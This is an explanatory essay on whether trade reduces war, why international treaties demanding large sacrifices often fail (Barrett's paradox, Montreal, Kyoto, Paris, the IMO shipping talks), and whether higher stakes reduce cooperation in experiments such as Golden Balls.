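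Katherine Barbieri found that countries with closer trade ties had more disputes. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, point out that her tests left out distance. Neighbours trade more and also fight more, so tests that ignore distance can make trade appear to cause conflict. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, reran the tests on data from 1950 to 1992 and still found that trade reduced conflict.

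Conflict could also reduce trade, because countries that expect to fight may stop trading first. *Causes of Peace*, a follow-up study of 1885 to 1992, used earlier trade to predict later disputes and earlier disputes to predict later trade. It found that trade reduced disputes, especially those that killed soldiers, and that disputes reduced trade. Research cited in *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) suggests that the benefits of trade depend on how rich the countries are.

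Erik Gartzke thinks the volume of trade matters less than free markets. In a chapter for the Cato Institute (2005), he argued that free economies help reduce conflict between states. His article "The Capitalist Peace" (2007) examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992 and measured how open their capital markets were by how many restrictions governments placed on moving money. Pairs with open capital markets, high incomes and similar foreign-policy interests had fewer disputes. Once he allowed for these three conditions, democracy no longer made a clear difference.

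Gartzke argues that open markets can help rivals learn each other's hidden resolve without fighting. When a leader in an open economy threatens war, frightened investors take their money out, and that loss shows the rival that the threat is serious. In 2011 Allan Dafoe challenged Gartzke's result on democracy, which he traced to missing data and the way the study handled time. His criticism applies less to the link between open markets and peace.

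### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues asked why a period of rapidly growing trade had not brought fewer wars. In their model, each side in a dispute has information the other lacks, so it is tempted to exaggerate its strength. If war would badly harm both sides, they fear it enough to resist this temptation and settle. When war would do less harm, they exaggerate more and talks are more likely to fail.

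For two similar countries, the chance that a dispute escalates is about 1 − (*w*/*V*)², where *w* is the share of its living standard each country would lose by fighting and *V* measures the uncertainty about the other side. Trade affects *w* in two ways. War makes goods from the enemy more expensive, which hurts more if the two countries trade a lot. War also destroys part of each country's own production, which hurts less if the country already buys many of its goods elsewhere.

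In the following example, war destroys a fifth of each country's productive capacity and raises the cost of trade between them by 40%, while other trade continues as before. The example assumes that *V* is 30% and that buyers can substitute one country's goods for another's fairly easily (an elasticity of 5).

| Imports from each other (share of income) | Imports from everyone else | Loss from war | Chance that a dispute escalates |
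|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 24.3% | 34% |
| 4% | 30% | 25.1% | 30% |
| 2% | 60% | 22.8% | 42% |
| 4% | 60% | 23.6% | 38% |

Doubling trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while doubling their trade with everyone else raises it. Doubling both raises the risk slightly. This last result depends on each country having many trading partners. If the world consisted of two blocs, freer trade between them would lower the risk of war.

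Martin and colleagues tested the model on pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, counting a conflict whenever a state displayed or used force. The main test covers 223,788 observations, one per pair per year, including 1,223 conflicts. They first checked whether war affects trade as the model assumes. In their preferred estimate, a conflict cut trade between the two sides by more than 35%, and recovery took about 17 years. Trade with other countries hardly changed.

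Trade had large effects on conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. Their average risk of conflict in 2000 was 4.46%. It would have been 4.81% if trade between them had stayed at its 1970 level, 3.41% if only their trade with other countries had, and 3.67% if both had. Thirty years of growing trade had therefore raised the risk by about a fifth. The effects were tiny for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

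The evidence that trade with other countries makes war between two countries more likely is stronger than the evidence that trade between the two makes it less likely. When the researchers compared each pair only with itself over time, the benefit of trade between the two countries was no longer clear, which they attribute to poor trade records for countries in conflict. They also used changes in trade that had little to do with a pair's quarrels, such as European tariff cuts for poor countries, and again found that the two kinds of trade had opposite effects.

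The finding about other trade fits badly with Oneal and Russett, who found that high global interdependence reduced conflict for all pairs of countries, even those that traded little with each other. The studies cover different periods and measure trade differently, so neither settles the question.

### The case of 1914

The First World War is the hardest case for the view that trade keeps the peace. Trade had grown for decades before it, and Germany was one of Britain's best customers. Martin and colleagues note that this first era of globalisation brought many conflicts and ended in a world war. The war also fits their own model poorly, because under that model two blocs that traded heavily with each other should have been less likely to fight.

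Readers of Hobson and Lenin can cite the scramble for colonies and the German chancellor's war aims of September 1914, which included a customs union dominated by Germany, as evidence that commercial rivalry led to the First World War. Copeland argues that German leaders feared Britain, France and Russia would shut them out of markets and raw materials. But the chancellor drew up his war aims after the fighting began. Britain still had free trade, and its voters had rejected tariffs in 1906. In June 1914 Britain and Germany had also reached a draft agreement on the Baghdad Railway, one of their main commercial disputes.

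Defenders of the commercial peace reply that the First World War did not begin among the countries that traded most with each other. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the closely linked western powers had settled several earlier crises. The crisis of July 1914 started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, drew in Russia, and reached the others through their alliances. McDonald, who also examines 1914 in *The Invisible Hand of Peace*, argues that peace depends on private property and competitive markets rather than on the amount of trade, so governments that owned railways and protected industries could still go to war despite heavy trade.

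Both readings are compatible with the fear of Russia's growing army, which had little to do with trade. At most, 1914 shows that heavy trade can fail to prevent a war. One case cannot show whether war would have been more likely without that trade.

### Do firms want war?

Hobson's theory predicts that financiers will favour war, but London's financiers did not in 1914. As the crisis grew, the governor of the Bank of England told David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, that the City opposed British intervention. Britain declared war anyway, so the bankers did not cause the war and lacked the influence to stop it.

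In 2013 the political scientist Stephen Brooks argued that in advanced countries no business group now lobbies for war. Colonies once offered firms protected markets and cheap land, but today a firm that wants foreign resources or customers can usually invest abroad, which is cheaper than conquest. Brooks also thinks firms seldom need to lobby for peace, because leaders can see how markets would react to a war. Oil companies' reluctance to invest in Venezuela after the 2026 raid fits his argument. But lobbying often happens in private, so a lack of evidence that firms want war doesn't prove that they don't. Firms that don't want war may also push for tariffs or arms sales that raise tension.

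Brooks's argument does not cover poor countries with weak governments. Berman, Couttenier, Rohner and Thoenig (2017) studied mines and violence across Africa from 1997 to 2010. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide, recorded where firms extracted any of 14 minerals, and tested whether violence in the mining squares rose when the world price of the local mineral rose. No single African mine has much effect on world prices, so local fighting is unlikely to explain the price changes.

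Higher prices brought more violence around the mines. The researchers estimated that the rise in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average violence in African countries over the period. Groups that captured a mining area went on to fight more elsewhere, which suggests that mines paid for their campaigns. This is evidence that a more valuable prize leads to more fighting, but the fighting was mostly inside countries, between governments, rebels and militias, and competition between mining companies did not start it.

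### Tariffs and export controls since 2018

In 2018 the United States began to raise tariffs on Chinese goods, from an average of about 3% to 19% in two years, and China retaliated. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. China later restricted exports of gallium and rare earths.

Most of the theories above imply that such measures raise the risk of war. In Martin and colleagues' model, the two countries lose less by fighting if they trade less with each other and if they replace the lost goods with imports from elsewhere. In Copeland's theory, controls can raise the risk of war even while trade remains high, if they convince a government that tighter restrictions will follow. Supporters answer that the controls slow China's military progress and leave the United States less open to pressure. If they are right, the controls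 could prevent a war that more trade would not.

Recent research mostly measures the effect of tension on trade, not the reverse. Economists at the International Monetary Fund, led by Gita Gopinath, reported in 2024 that trade between countries leaning towards the United States and those leaning towards China had fallen about 12% relative to trade within each group since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Thoenig has adapted the earlier model to estimate how cutting trade ties changes the cost of war, but he applies relationships from past decades to the present, and his estimates do not show that recent restrictions have caused any conflict.

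Eight years is too short to tell from one pair of countries whether trade restrictions raise the risk of a serious clash. If the restrictions doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the chance of eight years without a clash would fall only from 92% to 85%, so peace would be likely either way. Comparing many pairs would help, but governments tend to restrict trade with countries they already distrust, and those pairs would be more likely to clash even if the restrictions had no effect.

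Russia and Ukraine show how hard it is to separate the effect of trade on war from the effect of war on trade. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's exports in the years before it seized Crimea in 2014, so heavy trade did not protect Ukraine then. By 2021 Russia's share had fallen to about 5%, and the full invasion followed in 2022. The decline in trade may have left Russia with less to lose by invading, but the earlier fighting was a main reason for the decline.

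## Do treaties fail when they ask for large sacrifices?

Governments that want to stop overfishing, pollution or tax competition often sign a treaty, but no higher authority can make them keep it. According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, such treaties fail when they require large sacrifices. Game theory supports a narrower claim, that treaties among many countries tend to achieve least when the potential gains from cooperation are largest. Some demanding treaties have still worked, usually because the members could pay reluctant countries to join or deny outsiders something they valued.

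### What "large" can mean

A treaty's sacrifices can be called large because each member has to give up a lot, or because each is strongly tempted to break the rules while the others keep them. People also sometimes mean that the treaty has to bring about a great deal of change, so that the countries would gain much more in total by cooperating than by acting separately.

A treaty that asks for a large sacrifice may still give countries little temptation to cheat. Suppose two countries agree to build a bridge from opposite banks of a river, at a cost of 100 each, and the finished bridge is worth 150 to each. Neither is tempted to stop halfway, because half a bridge is worth nothing. A pollution limit that costs each country only 10 may be harder to keep, since a country that ignores it still benefits from its neighbours' cuts.

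### Barrett's paradox

The economist Scott Barrett gave the best-known analysis of the problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He looked for self-enforcing treaties, which can survive without an outside enforcer because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simple example, each of 100 identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10. Each cut brings a benefit *b* to every country, including the one that makes it. Because *b* is less than 10, no country would cut alone. Treaty members decide together, and they cut only if their combined cuts are worth at least 10 to each of them.

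Suppose first that *b* is 3. Three members would each get 9 from their cuts and pay 10, so they would not cut. Four members each get 12 and pay 10, a net gain of 2. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver gets nothing instead of 2, so all four stay. An outsider gets 12 without paying anything. If it joined, it would get 15 and pay 10, a net gain of only 5, so it stays out.

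If *b* is only 0.11, the members need 91 cuts to cover their costs, since 91 × 0.11 is 10.01. If one of the 91 leaves, the remaining 90 would lose by cutting, so they would stop. An outsider gets 10.01 for free and would get only 0.12 by joining, after the cost of cutting.

| | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a cut | 10 | 10 |
| What one country gains by not cutting when all the others cut | 7 | 9.89 |
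| Members of the stable treaty | 4 | 91 |
| Total gain under the stable treaty | 1,160 | 91 |
| Total gain if all 100 countries cut | 29,000 | 100 |

The small treaty captures 4% of a large possible gain, while the big one captures 91% of a very small gain. The two cases differ in the total gain available, not in the cost of a cut, and the temptation not to cut is stronger in the case where 91 countries join. When each cut brings a large benefit, a handful of countries can profit from acting together, and no other country has a reason to help them.

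Raising the cost of a cut makes the stable treaty larger, contrary to the race-to-the-bottom argument. If a cut costs 20 and still brings every country 3, members gain from cutting together only when there are at least seven of them, so the stable treaty grows from four members to seven.

The four members stay only because one departure would end the treaty. Members of real treaties do not always give up when one leaves. When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, in 2011, the other countries with targets did not abandon theirs. If the remaining members carry on, a country that leaves saves 10 and loses 3, so it gains by leaving however many members there are.

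Countries can also choose how much pollution to cut, rather than only whether to cut it. In one such example, published by the FAO, ten countries share a polluted resource, and each gets 3,800 without a treaty. The stable treaty has three members, who get 4,600 each, while the outsiders get 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. Total gains rise from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, shows that in this type of model the limit is three members whatever the cost and benefit of cutting.

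### When a higher cost does matter

Barrett's 1994 paper also has a model in which the countries meet year after year. The repeated fish game relied on the threat that one breach would end cooperation for good. Barrett doubts that countries would follow through on this threat, because after a breach every country, including the victims, would do better by cooperating again. He therefore allows only punishments that countries would be willing to carry out.

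According to an FAO table, at most 67 very patient countries can keep up full cooperation under this rule if a unit of pollution reduction costs 0.99, and at most 102 can if it costs 0.65. A group of 100 could therefore cooperate fully at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

In this example, a higher cost reduces cooperation but also raises the total gain from cooperating. Reductions stop being useful after 100 units. Without a treaty, the 100 countries would make 35 units of reductions at a cost of 0.65 and only one at 0.99. With full cooperation they would make about 99 units in both cases. Full cooperation therefore adds about 64 units at the lower cost and 98 at the higher cost, where the gain from it is more than twice as large.

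Later papers confirmed the paradox mainly with simulations. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, derived all its parts algebraically thirty years after the original paper. Their proof shows that the conclusion follows from the model, not that governments behave as the model assumes. Barrett found in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) that three countries are too many to cooperate fully on some problems, while even 200 are not too many on others.

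### When larger treaties are stable

Small changes to the assumptions can produce much larger treaties. In one version, a country deciding whether to leave considers how the others will respond. If the basic limit is three members, a treaty of four is unstable, because one member can leave and the other three will stay. But a treaty of five is stable. If one country left, another would follow, and the first would lose more from the collapse to three than it saved by leaving. By the same reasoning, treaties of 8, 13 and 20 members are also stable.

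Harstad describes a different reason to stay in a treaty. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon hold back on wind farms and other clean technology, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply and ends up with a stricter limit. A full group of members therefore prefers a long agreement. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping it will come back, and everyone invests less in the meantime. The lower investment hurts the absent country too, so it has more reason to join. The effect depends on the order in which countries invest and negotiate, and it disappears in some versions of the model.

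A treaty can also attract more members by requiring less. Suppose the members count only a fraction *w* of the benefit that their cuts bring to one another. The largest stable treaty then has 1 + 2/*w* members, which is three if *w* is 1 and 21 if *w* is 0.1. Each member of the largest stable treaty makes the same cut whatever *w* is, so the treaty with 21 members achieves seven times the total cuts of the treaty with three.

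But a modest treaty that everyone joins would still achieve little. With 100 countries, a *w* of about 0.02 would bring everyone in, but in Harstad's model such a treaty would capture only about 4% of the gain from full cooperation. The three-member treaty would capture about 0.1%.

Harstad reports that differences between countries often make treaties smaller, while *The anti-paradox of cooperation* argues that they can be an asset. If a cut costs country B 10 and is worth 30 to country A, A can pay B 20 to make it, and both are 10 better off.

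Splitting the negotiations may also help. A VoxEU column reports that two separate treaties do noticeably better than one when few countries are involved, as with acid rain in a single region, but that the second treaty adds little when many are involved.

### Why states keep most of their treaties

Governments obey most of the treaties they sign. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded in 1993 that breaches usually come from unclear rules or weak administration, and that help and discussion therefore work better than punishment. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued instead that compliance is high because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

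In the fishery with two users, both would comply with a treaty that limited each to the 40 boat-days it would choose anyway, but the treaty would save no fish. A limit of 30 would raise both users' profits but tempt each to cheat. Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

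Their argument implies that a high compliance rate is weak evidence that a treaty works. The argument doesn't show that most treaties leave their members' behavior unchanged, because nobody can observe what the members would have done without them. A state may also keep a demanding promise because it wants to protect its reputation.

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, thinks both sides of this debate neglect participation. A state can usually leave a treaty by giving notice, and then it no longer has to comply. The worst breach a member can commit is to behave as though it had never joined. So a treaty with penalties strong enough to keep countries in can also deter cheating, because deterring cheating takes smaller penalties.

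### Four environmental treaties

The histories of four treaties suggest that penalties for staying out, and payments for joining, matter more than the size of the task.

| Treaty | Countries that accepted limits | Penalty for staying out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | 4 | No share of the skins, and no market for seals killed at sea | The seals recovered |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Nearly all | No trade with members in the banned chemicals | Members ended nearly all production of them |
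| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, 1997 | 37 | None | The United States never joined and Canada left |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | Nearly all, at levels they chose themselves | None | Pledges fall far short of the common goal |

By 1911, hunting at sea had nearly wiped out the fur seals of the North Pacific. Hunters in boats lost many of the seals they shot, and they killed mothers whose pups then starved on land. It was cheaper and less destructive to kill a limited number of young males on the breeding islands, which belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. These three countries and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to ban the hunt at sea.

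The 1911 fur seal treaty required Canadian and Japanese sealers to give up an entire industry. In return, the United States and Russia each gave Canada 15% of the skins they took on land and gave Japan another 15%. The members also refused to import skins from seals killed at sea, which made it less attractive for sealers from other countries to take over the hunt. The treaty lasted until Japan left in 1941, and by then the main herd had grown to well over a million. It supports Barrett's view that a small group of countries can cooperate deeply, though the seals were an unusually easy case because they came ashore on a few islands where guards could protect them.

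The Montreal Protocol is usually cited as proof that a treaty can be both broad and deep, but its cost was low compared with its benefit. It first required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and later versions required them to stop altogether. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the United States would gain more than $1 trillion by acting alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. A country in that position benefits from cutting its use whatever the others do, so it does not face a prisoner's dilemma.

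Poorer countries had less to gain and less money to spend. From 1990 the richer members paid the poorer countries' extra costs through a fund, and the ban on trade with non-members made it expensive to stay out. Barrett points out that the payments did not remove free riding, because the rich countries then had to be willing to pay. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and it backed down.

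Barrett thinks the trade ban was believable because it also protected the countries that imposed it. Without the ban, factories making the chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol had no such protection. Its negotiators concentrated on emissions targets, which averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for rich countries. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it withdrew.

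The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets, some by buying emission credits from others. Much of that success came easily because industry in Russia and eastern Europe had shrunk after 1990. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that Kyoto reduced emissions inside countries with targets by about 7%, but did not reduce the emissions caused by what their people consumed, because imports from countries without targets rose. Kyoto's cuts were too small to show whether a treaty with deep cuts would have failed, but they do show that even moderate cuts can drive members away when there is no penalty for leaving.

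### Paris after ten years

Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, and nobody can punish it for missing the target or choosing an easy one. Harstad treats Paris as an example of a modest treaty that attracts many members. The agreement's goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculated in October 2026 that emissions will fall by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035 if countries fully carry out their current pledges. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot would require a 45% cut (Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, 2026). The pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming and current policies to 2.8°C (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026). The pledges would therefore reduce warming by only about 0.2°C more than current policies, as Downs and colleagues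 would expect. But some current policies may exist because of Paris, so the treaty's full effect could be larger.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, according to Climate Resource's *One year on* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress.

The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its main political text. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels that many developing countries would not accept.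 In both accounts, any text strong enough for one group was too strong for the other. The conference decides by consensus, so either group could block a text.

### What treaties change on average

A 2022 review led by Steven Hoffman covered 224 studies of treaty effects and pooled the results of 82 of the stronger ones. It concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that some had produced unwanted ones. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception. Among treaties on the environment, human rights, war and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to improve results.

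If a country breaks its promise to lower tariffs, its partners can raise theirs against that country alone. Most environmental treaties lack this advantage. For example, a country that breaks a climate treaty can't be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate. This difference may explain why trade agreements succeed more often better than the size of the sacrifice does, since trade agreements also impose high costs on some industries.

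The finding on enforcement is weaker than it appears. Few treaties outside trade and finance have strong enforcement, and states may accept it mainly when they already intend to comply. The pooled average also hides successes such as the Montreal Protocol. Many of the studies compared members with non-members, which can overstate or understate a treaty's effect because governments that join differ from those that don't.

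### Standards instead of limits

In slides on the Paris Agreement, Barrett argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. Negotiators should therefore look for rules that each country will want to follow once enough others do, as in a stag hunt.

His favourite example is oil tankers. An empty tanker takes on seawater to stay steady, and crews used to put this water in the oil tanks, then pump it out along with leftover oil before loading. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil a ship could release, but nobody could watch tankers in mid-ocean, and crews often ignored the limit. Rules agreed in the 1970s instead required new large tankers to have separate tanks for seawater. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and member countries could refuse entry to ships without them.

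Suppose the separate tanks cost an owner 6, and losing access to every port would cost 20. If a share *p* of ports refuses ships without the tanks, an owner who doesn't build them loses 20*p*, so building them pays once more than 30% of ports refuse. Owners then comply for their own profit, wherever they register their ships. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in 1994 that nearly all tankers followed the equipment rule, though it cost owners much more than the old limit. The high cost did not prevent compliance, because owners no longer gained by breaking the rule.

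Standards of this kind, like California's limits on car exhaust, suit products that cross borders, but are harder to find for power stations or cattle farms. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) therefore recommends splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol made such an agreement for hydrofluorocarbons, the strong greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the older chemicals.

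### Trade penalties

Trade penalties could also turn a climate treaty into a stag hunt. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

The example of 100 countries shows how such a tariff could work. Each cut still costs 10 and brings every country 3, so joining costs a country a net 7 if its decision does not affect the others' cuts. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.1. Staying out of a 20-member club costs only 2, so nobody else joins, but once the club has more than 70 members, staying out costs more than 7 and every remaining country joins. Both a club of all 100 countries and no club at all are therefore stable.

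If a cut costs 12, the club needs more than 90 members before the rest will join. If it costs 13 or more, the last country will stay out even when all the others have joined. In this case treaties do fail when they ask for large sacrifices, for the same reason that a fixed fine stops working when the stakes grow. Nordhaus's simulations with 15 regions show a similar pattern. Tariffs of a few per cent brought in most regions when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but a 10% tariff did not achieve full participation at $100.

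*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) also finds that tying trade to a common good produces a coordination game at best. Barrett doubts that large countries would follow through on threatened tariffs, because tariffs also harm the countries that impose them. Nordhaus's model leaves out the possibility that countries outside the club would retaliate with their own tariffs.

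The EU's carbon border charge is narrower than a climate club. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Importers can deduct any carbon price the maker has already paid at home, so the exporting country's government can collect the money itself, as with the global minimum tax. Because the charge covers so few goods, it costs most countries far less than deep emissions cuts would. It therefore gives them a reason to price carbon in their export industries but little reason to go further. Many developing countries objected to it at Antalya as a unilateral trade measure.

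### The shipping talks

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Ships can be checked in port, so a global rule should be easier to enforce than the Paris pledges. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework. Ships would have to use steadily cleaner fuels or pay for exceeding emissions limits, and the money would help developing countries clean up their fleets.

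In October 2025, IMO members put off adopting the framework for a year, which the IMO (2025) said they would use to work towards consensus. Before that meeting, the United States had threatened governments that supported the framework with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. Governments can therefore also use trade penalties to try to stop a treaty.

The members met again in the first week of December 2026 and did not vote. They agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under it, ships would have to comply from 2030, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). The outline replaces the original two levels of targets with one, at least at first, and leaves the numbers undecided. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying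 into the fund, and some could earn a return on those investments, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains.

The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to a handful of countries. Most members, including China, Brazil and the EU, supported the framework, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers led the opposition. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended not forcing a vote, arguing that a split would make it harder to write and apply the detailed rules.

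An oil exporter may expect to lose from cleaner fuels even if every other country complies, so it has no reason to want the treaty. This differs from free riding in Barrett's models, where every country gains if all of them cooperate. Shipowners, who would have to buy the new fuels, were less hostile than the oil producers. Their main association, the International Chamber of Shipping, said it was disappointed that the talks had ended without a final agreement. It wants one global rule to replace regional charges such as the EU's, so that its members do not pay twice for the same emissions.

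## Do people cooperate less when more is at stake?

Barrett's treaty models assume that each country counts only its own gains and losses. Real people often cooperate with strangers even when they would gain more by defecting. If they do this only when the sacrifice is small, agreements that require large sacrifices would fail even among people of goodwill. Experiments give that worry limited support. Multiplying all the sums in a game usually changes behaviour little. People do become less generous when they can see that they must give up more to be generous, but they cooperate more when they would lose more by failing together.

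### Split or steal

Each episode of the British television show *Golden Balls* (2007 to 2009) ended with a game close to a prisoner's dilemma. Two finalists secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied the choices of 574 finalists. The jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150 and averaged £13,416, or more than $20,000. About a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than a typical British worker earned in a year.

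Overall, 53% of players chose to split. When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73% did. The rate fell to about 45% for larger jackpots, with no clear further decline above about £1,500. Someone playing for £50,000 was about as likely to split as someone playing for £5,000.

£500 was more than a week's pay for most viewers but small by the standards of the show. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts" and think contestants judged the jackpot by what they might have been playing for. Before a random draw fixed the jackpot, the host announced the highest amount it could reach. In the early episodes, doubling this maximum raised the chance that a finalist would split by more than 12 percentage points, even when the actual jackpot was the same. The effect disappeared in later episodes, probably because new contestants knew from watching the show what a normal jackpot was.

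The television audience makes these results hard to apply elsewhere. A contestant may give up a few hundred pounds, but not several thousand, to look generous in front of millions of viewers. The drop from 73% to 45% would then reflect how much people will pay to make a good impression, not how much they care about the other player. The audience could also reduce cooperation, since contestants may fear looking foolish.

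The game on *Golden Balls* also differs from the fish game. A finalist who expects the other to steal gets nothing either way, and so loses nothing by splitting, whereas a state that limits its fleet while its neighbour overfishes ends up worse off than if it had overfished too. A lone thief on the show destroys nothing, because the thief takes what two sharers would have divided. The show is therefore a better test of whether people will share a prize than of whether they will protect a resource.

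About half of the finalists promised to split, and they were 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who didn't. Their opponents were no more likely to split after hearing a promise. The size of the jackpot mattered less on other shows. On the American show *Friend or Foe*, where the average prize was about $3,500, cooperation hardly changed with the amount.

### Raising the stakes without an audience

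Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2006), in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?*, ran a cleaner test with 120 high-school pupils in Cape Town. In groups of four, each pupil received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member, so contributing it cost the pupil half a token but left the group one token better off. Tokens were worth five times as much money for half of the pupils, who earned about 339 rand on average in a two-hour session, against 65 rand for the others. Casual labourers earned between 5 and 25 rand an hour at the time.

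Pupils with the low stakes contributed 34.4% of their tokens, and those with the high stakes contributed 32.9%. In a second game, where pupils could pay to reduce the earnings of people who had contributed little, they contributed 41.2% and 40.9% respectively. Punishment was slightly less common with the high stakes, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With only 60 pupils in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The pupils played each game only once, so the study cannot show whether cooperation would have lasted.

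Multiplying all the payoffs by five leaves their proportions unchanged, like the tenfold increase in the fish game, so it gives a selfish player no new reason to cooperate or defect. It is more surprising that pupils who were willing to give away a third of a small sum were also willing to give away a third of a large one.

Other experiments with people mostly agree, according to a short review in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a paper mainly about language models. When the stakes rise, contributions to common pots change little, and people deciding how much to give a stranger give a slightly smaller share. Higher pay reduces variation in behaviour more often than it changes the average. In 134 Honduran villages, where the stakes were large compared with people's incomes, cooperation depended mainly on who the other players were and how people reacted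 to them, according to *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025).

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found a clear exception in 2016, in prisoner's dilemma experiments with 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students. The same people played for several sums, and they cooperated more in the games with lower stakes, whatever the absolute amounts. The researchers called them "moral bargain hunters", who do the right thing when it costs little. People who saw only one sum had nothing to compare it with. This fits the early episodes of *Golden Balls*, and it may explain why studies that give each person a single stake seldom find an effect.

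Governments usually negotiate over several possible limits at once, with estimates of what each would cost, so the Tokyo result may be a better guide to treaty talks than the Cape Town one. However, neither experiment involved people deciding on behalf of a country.

### Temptation, risk and the gain from cooperating

The payoffs in a game can also change relative to one another. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel 2018) reviewed 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and compared two measures. "Temptation" is the share of a lone defector's payoff that it gains by defecting instead of cooperating. In the fish game, a state that overfishes alone gets 4 instead of 3, so the temptation is 1/4, or 25%. "Risk" is the share of the mutual defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. In the fish game, a state that shows restraint alone gets 0 instead of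 1, so the risk is 100%.

Risk best explained the differences in cooperation in games that people played once, while temptation explained them better in games that the same players repeated a fixed number of times. On the LSE's business blog, Mengel concluded that people who meet only once often fail to cooperate out of fear of exploitation rather than greed. Mengel sees *Golden Balls* as an example, because the temptation to steal was large but a finalist lost nothing by splitting with a thief. If so, policies that protect cooperators would achieve more than policies that make cheating less attractive.

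Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the result for games played once depends on which games are included. Some games in Mengel's data were not strict prisoner's dilemmas, and in others the pair earned at least as much together when one cheated as when both cooperated. Removing both kinds left 36 of the 73 games, and in these neither risk nor temptation had a clear effect on cooperation. However, a sample this small could miss a real effect.

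They then ran their own experiments with 1,993 people. In the main experiments, mutual cooperation always paid 500 points, and the other payoffs varied so that temptation, risk and the gain from cooperating each took a low and a high value. The gain is the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as a share of the payoff for mutual cooperation. The table gives average cooperation rates across the eight games.

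| What rises | Students who played all eight games | Online workers who played all eight | Online workers who played one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation, from 17% to 38% | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| Risk, from 55% to 90% | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |
| Gain from cooperating, from 20% to 60% | 32% → 42% | 46% → 52% | 52% → 59% |

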